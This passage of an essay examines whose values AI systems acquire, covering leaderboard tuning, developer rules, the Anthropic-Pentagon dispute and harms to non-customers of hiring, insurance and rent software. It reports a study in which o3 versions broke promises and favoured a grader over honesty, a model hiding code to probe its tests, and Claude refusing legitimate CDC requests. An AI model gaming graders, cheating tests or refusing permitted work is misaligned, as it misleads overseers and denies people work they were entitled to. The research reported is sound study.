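In spring 2025, a new Llama 4 model that Meta entered in LMArena's ranking took second place, behind one of Google's. Its answers were longer and more engaging than the public version's, and full of emoji, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", but many people assumed it was the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported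 that the public version did much worse when it joined the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. A company that enters many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

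The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that such a gap was within the normal margin of error. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead over another should win only about 51.6% of the votes between them.

Training on the site's data may matter more. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

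Even if Arena is right about all of this, the Llama 4 entry shows that a company can tune a model to win strangers' votes and then release a different one. Voters choose between two answers without relying on either, so they have less reason than a customer to check whether the longer, livelier one is correct. In this case, people noticed the difference within days of being able to use the public version, which corrected the impression the votes had given.

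### When nobody's approval is the target

Some training uses an automatic check, which developers call a *grader*, to score a model's answers and reward those that pass. The model might learn to do what its developer intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during training, and wrote thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader wanted one thing and somebody else wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of each version on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in how the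 two copies then behaved showed whose preference the model followed.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. For half of the copies, the documents described OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task. For the other half, the leaders wanted the task finished and the grader rewarded honesty.

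| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that honesty scored well, but much less honest when it had learned that honesty scored badly. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

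The team also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leaders, which side the models followed changed much less, so training had made them more responsive to the grader in particular.

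These were unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, so the results don't show that the o3 OpenAI released would break its promises. The increase was clear on some coding tasks and weak or uncertain on others. The method also showed a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to please users slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think the training hadn't fully worked, but the result still makes the comparisons between users and graders somewhat less certain.

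Still, the result is a problem for both main views of whose values AI systems acquire. Hanson expects systems that are pressed to act on our values to end up holding them. In this experiment, steady pressure to score well produced models whose honesty depended heavily on whether it raised their score. Customers choosing between products can't easily see that, because they see only a model's behavior, which may be good for as long as the model expects to be checked.

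AI serves its deployer only if the model follows the people who instruct it, but the later o3 often acted against what it had learned OpenAI's own leaders wanted. An airline or an employer has even less control, since it usually can't change how the developer trained the model. The grader has no wishes of its own for the model to serve. It is a proxy the developer chose, so a model that pursues it serves the developer only as far as the developer has managed to write down its own aims.

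That may be quite far. Developers keep improving their graders, and customers benefit when a model learns to write programs that pass real tests. Programmers also complain when a model cheats, which gives companies a reason to stop it, though they haven't yet managed to. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. The model hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

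METR caught this because it was looking for it and could inspect the model's work. A software company can do the same and also keep some of its tests out of the model's reach.

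## How far companies can depart from what their users want

A software company that catches its AI model cheating on tests can buy a different one. How readily customers leave matters to both main views of whose values AI systems take on. If customers leave at the first disappointment, companies have to give them what they want, as the inheritance argument says. The more disappointment customers tolerate, the more freedom a company has to serve a sponsor, promote its owner's politics or follow a moral principle.

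For a single user, the company's room is roughly

room = (value of this product − value of the best alternative) + cost of switching

Suppose a woman values her chatbot at $30 a month and its best rival at $26. Switching would take her an evening's work, worth $24, or $2 a month over a year. The company can make the chatbot up to $6 a month worse for her before she would gain by leaving. It can go further with changes she doesn't notice. The company deserves $4 of that $6, because it comes from having the better product.

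### Google's test of worse results

The clearest measurement comes from search. Google handled about 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, when Bing, in second place, had about 6%. In 2020 Google studied how making its search results significantly worse would affect its income. It found that it could do so without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 antitrust ruling. Google also admitted that it changed its products without worrying that users might go elsewhere. The court called this "something only a firm with monopoly power could do".

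Revenue can hold steady even when users mind a decline in quality, because some people may click on more ads when the ordinary results get worse. The study also doesn't show that Google let quality fall as far as it could have. The same judge found that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had earned users' trust.

Both parts of the formula were large in Google's case. Its rivals were worse, and most people never tried them, because Google paid phone makers and browser companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default. A later opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* restates the finding that Google kept its monopolies through exclusive distribution agreements. Google therefore thought it worth spending billions to keep people from having to choose a search engine, even though its own was better.

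### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a model it had briefly made too flattering that spring, from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and protested. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

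OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) notes, although people on the free plan had lost it too. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

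In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That figure understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all and subscribers had to select it themselves. If one user in twenty pays (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Even by ChatGPT's user numbers from April 2025, 0.1% is about half a million people.

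OpenAI copied some of what those people liked. In the month before the retirement, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. TechRadar reported that OpenAI believed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had dealt with most of the complaints. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Businesses fared better than individuals, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API after removing it from ChatGPT.

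The inheritance argument holds up fairly well here. OpenAI could have ignored a small minority of users, but it still gave them a warmer model. Users could not keep a particular product, though, because a ChatGPT subscription buys access to whatever OpenAI currently offers.

### Moving to another chatbot

Leaving a chatbot should be easier than leaving a social network, because users don't need their friends to move too, most chatbots have a free plan, and people can use two at once. Habit still discourages people from switching, and so does the prospect of losing what the old chatbot has stored about them. Competitors have a reason to make that information easy to transfer. In March 2026, Anthropic offered people a way to import their stored memories from other chatbots into Claude.

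People do sometimes leave over a company's conduct. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government had broken with Anthropic. The next day, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated, and Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Very few people delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day, so the number who left may be small even though uninstalls nearly quadrupled. The figure also doesn't show how many people came back.

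Businesses seldom switch AI suppliers, but a supplier can still lose market share quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed business customers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had changed supplier, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of this market had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%. The market was growing so fast that new projects affected market share more than old ones, and businesses could choose a supplier afresh for each new project. Anthropic's sales have since overtaken OpenAI's, which fits this pattern.

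A developer in a growing market has to worry about next year's customers even if this year's are stuck with its product. The protection this gives users will weaken when growth slows, because by then most possible customers will already have a supplier and years of files and habits built around it.

### Whose politics the models carry

An AI system's answers about politics are a good place to look for the company's own preferences. Users disagree about politics, so no answer pleases all of them, and few people cancel a useful tool because of how it describes a senator.

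In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how models describe well-known political figures. They first asked each model an open question about a person, without mentioning politics. Then they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate how favourable the description was on a five-point scale. This method is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz. An early version covered 17 models and 4,339 people in English and Chinese, and the team later extended the study to all six official UN languages.

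Models from different parts of the world judged the same people differently. American models differed from one another on progressive values, in ways that matched common suspicions about the companies. But the same model also gave different judgments in different languages. A company's ideology doesn't change with the language, so some of what looks like the company's worldview must come from the model's training text.

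Buyl and colleagues also found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. The difference could come from the customers each company wants or from the laws it has to follow in each market, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans on the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. Participants saw the strongest lean in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in those of xAI, whose head, Elon Musk, had long complained about left-wing bias in AI.

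xAI's models came second, which suggests that developers do not simply pass on their leaders' politics. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so a company may have to work hard to make its models politically different from its competitors'.

When Westwood and colleagues also asked the models to take a neutral stance, participants found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. An extra instruction costs a company almost nothing, so it is a little surprising that competition hadn't already led companies to add one. They may not have known what people thought, or may have been free to ignore it.

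### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk set out to change his company's chatbot, Grok, and several episodes in 2025 showed how quickly an owner can do that and how badly it can go.

In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok spent several hours replying to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posted about. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without permission, and the company began publishing its prompts.

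By June, Musk was publicly complaining that Grok repeated what the mainstream media said. In July, xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI deleted posts and apologised. When xAI released Grok 4 that week, the programmer Simon Willison and others noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts, without being told to, before it gave an opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no views of its own and should therefore look up what the company or Musk thought.

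For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), the New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them, chiefly those about government and the economy. When Grok said that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and promised a fix. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. Musk was free to change Grok, but he could not do so very precisely. On about a third of the questions, mostly about social issues such as abortion, the answers had moved to the left.

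Customers set few visible limits on how far companies can depart from what users want. The US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million in the week after Grok's posts about Hitler. After public outcry, xAI did reverse its worst changes within hours or days, as OpenAI had with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but a slightly more conservative answer about taxes would not cause such an outcry.

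Musk also owned X, where most of the evidence is about the feed. Platformer reported in February 2023 that Musk had been angry that a post by President Biden drew more attention than his own, and that engineers then multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. This was a very direct use of an owner's freedom, but it concerns one man's posts and doesn't show what the feed does in general.

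In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers found that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts remained in their feeds after they switched to the chronological one.

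The experiment is strong evidence that ranking can change users' opinions without their asking, but it reveals little about Musk's intentions. Twitter's ranking already favoured right-leaning politicians before he bought the company, and software that rewards replies could produce the same result under an owner with no political views. The cause made little difference to the people in the experiment, though, and switching off the algorithm didn't reverse its effect on their opinions.

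### The rules that developers write down

OpenAI has published a Model Spec and Anthropic has published a constitution, which set out how their models should treat conflicting instructions. Both put the AI company's rules first, the deployer's instructions second and the user's requests third. OpenAI's document calls the deployer the "developer", and Anthropic's calls it the "operator". A deployer can give the model a name and a personality, restrict it to certain subjects and change many of its defaults. Users can adjust what the deployer has left open.

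That order supports the deployer view, but both documents also limit what deployers can do. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes these limits in more detail. Deployers may restrict the help that Claude gives users, but they "cannot actively turn Claude against user interests". Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk. It shouldn't deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests, or help to break consumer protection law in ways that harm them.

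Under these rules, the airline that would rather give a stranded passenger a voucher than the refund it owes her still has most of the freedom it wanted. It can have Claude mention the voucher first, or even forbid Claude to discuss refunds. If it does forbid this, Claude should still tell her that it can't help with refunds, so that she can call the airline. The airline can't have Claude tell her that no refund exists.

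OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, treats honesty towards the user as a strong default that deployers can explicitly override within limits, for instance to have the model play a human character. OpenAI also makes some commitments only for its own products, such as ChatGPT, including that people should have easy access to reliable information their safety depends on. People who use the same model on another company's website therefore have fewer commitments to rely on.

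Both companies also set written limits on themselves. The constitution says that Claude should weigh legal, financial or reputational harm to Anthropic, but shouldn't otherwise favour Anthropic's interests when it advises people. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them. That standard is much closer to users' considered preferences or well-being than to a count of return visits. However, customers didn't write the constitution or vote on it. If it serves them, that is because Anthropic's staff judged that it would, and possibly because staff expected customers to like the result.

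A written rule also works only if training gets the model to follow it. In the experiments with sponsored flights, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely disclosed the sponsorship when it suggested a sponsored flight unasked. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, Jack Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow situations.

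Even a developer that is free to choose its model's values can only approximate them through training, which can also make the model more restrictive than intended. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic presumably did not want to hinder a public health agency, and it worked with the government to fix the problem.

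### A large buyer against a developer

That incident later became evidence in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute tested what happens when a developer refuses one of the world's largest buyers. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts both sides accept.

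American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

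On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that somebody might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

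Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The agreement itself was worth at most about $100 million a year. That is roughly 0.2% of Anthropic's annual sales, which are now about as large as OpenAI's $50 billion, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. But Anthropic presented evidence that the wider ban might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

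Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and its willingness to risk such sums makes that believable. Refusing also had commercial advantages. Claude gained users that weekend, and a developer that competes for scarce researchers has to consider what they will tolerate. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

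Two courts have since reached opposite results, under different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Risk posed by Claude | No greater than that of any other "black box" model | Claude might not perform tasks the department needs |

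The judges disagreed partly about how much control a developer keeps over a model it has sold. The California court relied on evidence that Anthropic can't alter a deployed Claude, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The model doesn't change by itself, and the department tests each new version before using it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

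The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) considered how Anthropic shapes Claude before selling it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, and the company's restrictions had already stopped Claude from fulfilling some government users' requests. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had seen no evidence of malice and at the hearing called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

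Both courts' descriptions of the technology can be true, because a developer has the most freedom while it trains a model and very little once a customer runs that model on the customer's own systems. After the sale, only the effects of training remain in the model, and neither the seller nor the buyer can fully inspect them.

The department, meanwhile, switched suppliers, as the inheritance argument predicts a dissatisfied customer will. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By 5 October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, an article in the Korean outlet iNews24 that cites the BBC. The department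 had also expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

Even this buyer needed more than seven months to move away from Claude. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems, including a data platform called Maven that its analysts used to sort intelligence. A company with a smaller budget and no order from the president might well have decided the move wasn't worth it.

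Anthropic's refusal therefore changed who supplied the Pentagon more than it changed what the Pentagon could do. A restriction that only one company insists on tends to fail, because the buyer goes to its competitors. Hegseth had made clear in January that the Pentagon would do this, when he ordered that every new AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause. If all the leading developers had refused the clause, he would have had to give way, do without the best models or force a developer to comply.

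A developer has more room to depart from what its users want when no competitor can match its product. In April, while the ban was in force, White House officials held talks with Amodei about Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports cited in the California court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

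On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to. A victory for Anthropic would lift a penalty that no ordinary customer could have imposed, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Even the court that ruled for Anthropic held that the Pentagon may choose any supplier.

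## People who are affected but are not customers

When the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it bought from Anthropic's competitors. A job applicant who dislikes the software an employer uses to screen her can't choose a different vendor, because the employer is the customer. AI could give every customer exactly what they wanted and still harm people in her position.

### Direct and social alignment

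Suppose a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers a day down a quiet residential street. The shortcut is worth 50 cents to each driver, or $500 a day in all. The 200 households on the street each lose $4 a day through noise and danger, or $800 in all. The app does what its users want. A rival app that avoided the street would offer slower routes and lose drivers, so competition keeps the traffic there.

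*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *socially aligned* if it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. "Operator" here means whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so it covers both developer and deployer. The navigation app is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The $800 is an *externality*, a cost to people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated for it.

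Social alignment doesn't require removing every externality. If each household lost only $1 a day, the total harm would be $200 a day, less than the drivers gain, so the shortcut would be worth having. Korinek and Balwit discuss a tax as one remedy. A tax equal to the harm would be 80 cents a car in the first case, which is more than a driver gains, so drivers would stay on the main road. In the second case it would be 20 cents, and drivers would pay it and keep using the street.

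People seldom agree on how to value real harms. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no general method can turn everyone's individual rankings into one consistent ranking for society, except letting a single person decide. They therefore ask only that AI systems respect the choices society broadly agrees on, such as not discriminating against minorities.

The same behaviour can be a failure of direct or social alignment. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. If that dismays Mark, direct alignment failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment failed. Mark already has a reason to fix the first problem, but he won't have one for the second unless somebody else gives it to him.

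### Screening job applicants

Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is suing the company, says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest court filings. Two of the three disputed features measure how well an application matches a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two software companies built the features, while each employer writes its own job postings and decides whether to turn a feature on and how to configure it. The developers and the employer therefore choose the objective, and the applicant has no say in it.

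Employers have a reason to want accurate screening, because they lose good workers if it goes wrong, but this protects applicants only partly. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 40 of them could do it well, and the software wrongly rejects ten of those 40 because they are over 50. The employer still has 30 good candidates and may never notice. If other employers use the same software, it may reject the same ten people everywhere they apply.

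Job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its software discriminates, which nobody has yet proved. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide in claims of race, sex and disability discrimination. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company.

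On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject the nationwide classes. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens their experiences as evidence against the software, but it doesn't show whether older applicants did worse than similar younger ones at the 112 employers. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so nobody can use them for that comparison.

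### Predicting how long a patient needs care

In 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit that followed concerns software called nH Predict. According to a critic's account of the lawsuit, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), the software compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need.

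Lokken was a customer of the insurer, but he neither chose nor used the software, which the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth built. Predicting a patient's needs is a reasonable objective, and a doctor could treat the prediction as one piece of advice. But Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction (less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days), and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

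The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict software in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says that is a "faulty premise" because the software doesn't decide coverage. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show that the software caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

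The complaint's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. By those figures, if the insurer denied 10,000 claims, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%. But even if only a tenth of the denials were wrong, that would be 1,000 mistakes, and appeals would correct 18 of them.

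Appeals are more common across all private Medicare plans, which cover older Americans largely with public money. Potter reports that patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was reversed.

Two contract claims have survived, because UnitedHealth had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make these decisions. The trial would be about whether the company kept that promise, and an insurer that had promised less might have faced less liability. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit, and Cigna faces one over a different system.

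### Recommending rents

RealPage's software suggests what landlords should charge for their flats. RealPage chose the software's objective, which was to help its customers make more money, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Federal and state prosecutors allege that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents, discounts and vacancies, and that the software used it to recommend prices to competing landlords. The Justice Department also says some features limited price cuts and kept competitors' rents aligned.

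Tenants normally benefit when landlords undercut one another to fill empty flats. If the allegations are right, the software helped landlords by weakening that competition. A rival software company would have had to offer landlords something just as profitable, so competition between software companies wouldn't have helped tenants.

No court has decided whether RealPage or the landlords broke the law. Landlords don't have to accept the software's suggestions, as Newsday notes. The settlement with RealPage that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 includes no damages and no admission of wrongdoing. It would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, but RealPage could still train its models on such data once the data were at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts, and accept a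 monitor.

In a separate case, a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to throw out the states' lawsuit, which continues. A judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the city's own case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

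### An app its own users would pay to remove

A product can also harm people by putting them at a disadvantage if they are not customers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked what it would be worth to the students to have everyone leave, themselves included. Real money could depend on the answers. The table gives the averages for users of each app.

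| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| What they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The average user valued being on TikTok $59 more than being left out of it, and valued a campus without TikTok $28 more than being on it. A campus without TikTok was therefore worth $87 more to her than being left out. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $57.

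By the usual measure, TikTok made its users better off by $59 each. But much of that $59 is the value of avoiding exclusion, which would not exist if nobody used TikTok. In the version of their study published in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues again found that the apps benefited students by this measure but harmed them once it included the effects on non-users.

This problem is different from a lack of self-control, because a student who never scrolled longer than she intended could still join TikTok because her friends had. A competitor can't fix it, since no product that one student buys can remove TikTok from her campus. A rule that applies to everyone could. Australia introduced one in December 2025, when it barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms.

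The study covers only students, two apps and a short period, and people aren't used to putting a price on other people's absence from an app. Some participants may have imagined that their friends would meet in person, when those friends would really have moved to another app.

AI tools could create the same kind of trap. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and one pays $20 for an AI tool that improves her application. She moves ahead of the others, so they buy it too. Now everyone has roughly the same chance as before and is $20 poorer. None would give the tool up alone, though all might be glad if it disappeared. The tool may also do some good, such as helping people who write in a second language, but we can't tell from its sales how much people buy it for that benefit and how much they buy it just to keep up.

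### What law and reputation have achieved

Barnett counts regulation as part of the mechanism that gives AI human values, and Hanson expects liability to make companies careful. They could fairly reply that the companies in all three disputes are in court, and that law and reputation already make firms consider outsiders. But that reply changes the argument, because values that arrive this way come from voters, legislators and judges, and customers may not share them.

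The rent case supports the reply best. The proposed settlement specifies which data the software may use and how old the data must be, so prosecutors have intervened in the design of a commercial system on behalf of people who never bought it. Korinek and Balwit favour rules that apply directly to AI systems, partly because software can make wrongdoing easier to detect. An investigator would struggle to establish whether hundreds of loan officers are biased, but can test one algorithm on thousands of cases. Such a test also requires somebody to keep the right records, and in the Workday case the ages were missing.

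The law has been slow in all three cases. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Lokken's care in 2022, and a trial is unlikely before the end of 2027. The renters' settlement covers leases going back to October 2018. The payments may also be small compared with the gains. In December 2024 President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting algorithms had cost American tenants $3.8 billion in 2023, more than ten times the settlement fund. The administration was suing RealPage at the time, and its estimate may be too high, but even a quarter of that amount would exceed the whole fund.

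Rules that apply before anyone gets hurt could work faster. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias by race and sex. The audits don't have to cover age, so they wouldn't detect the age discrimination that the older applicants allege against Workday. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies they reviewed, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

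Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The rule addresses the risk that an employer blames the software while the software's supplier blames the employer.

New abilities can also make old laws inadequate, as Amodei argued about surveillance in the dispute with the Pentagon. Korinek and Balwit explain that this gap arises because surveillance used to take so much labour that governments watched only important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been unnecessary.

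A company's concern for its reputation protects people most when those it angers can take their money elsewhere. Workday needs a good reputation with employers, who may care about rejected applicants mainly because they might sue. Tenants can avoid a landlord with a bad reputation, but that does little good if nearby landlords use the same software. UnitedHealth has more to lose because its members can change plans. But most members choose a plan while they are well, and few will know how an insurer treats people who need weeks of rehabilitation.

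### Asking the public

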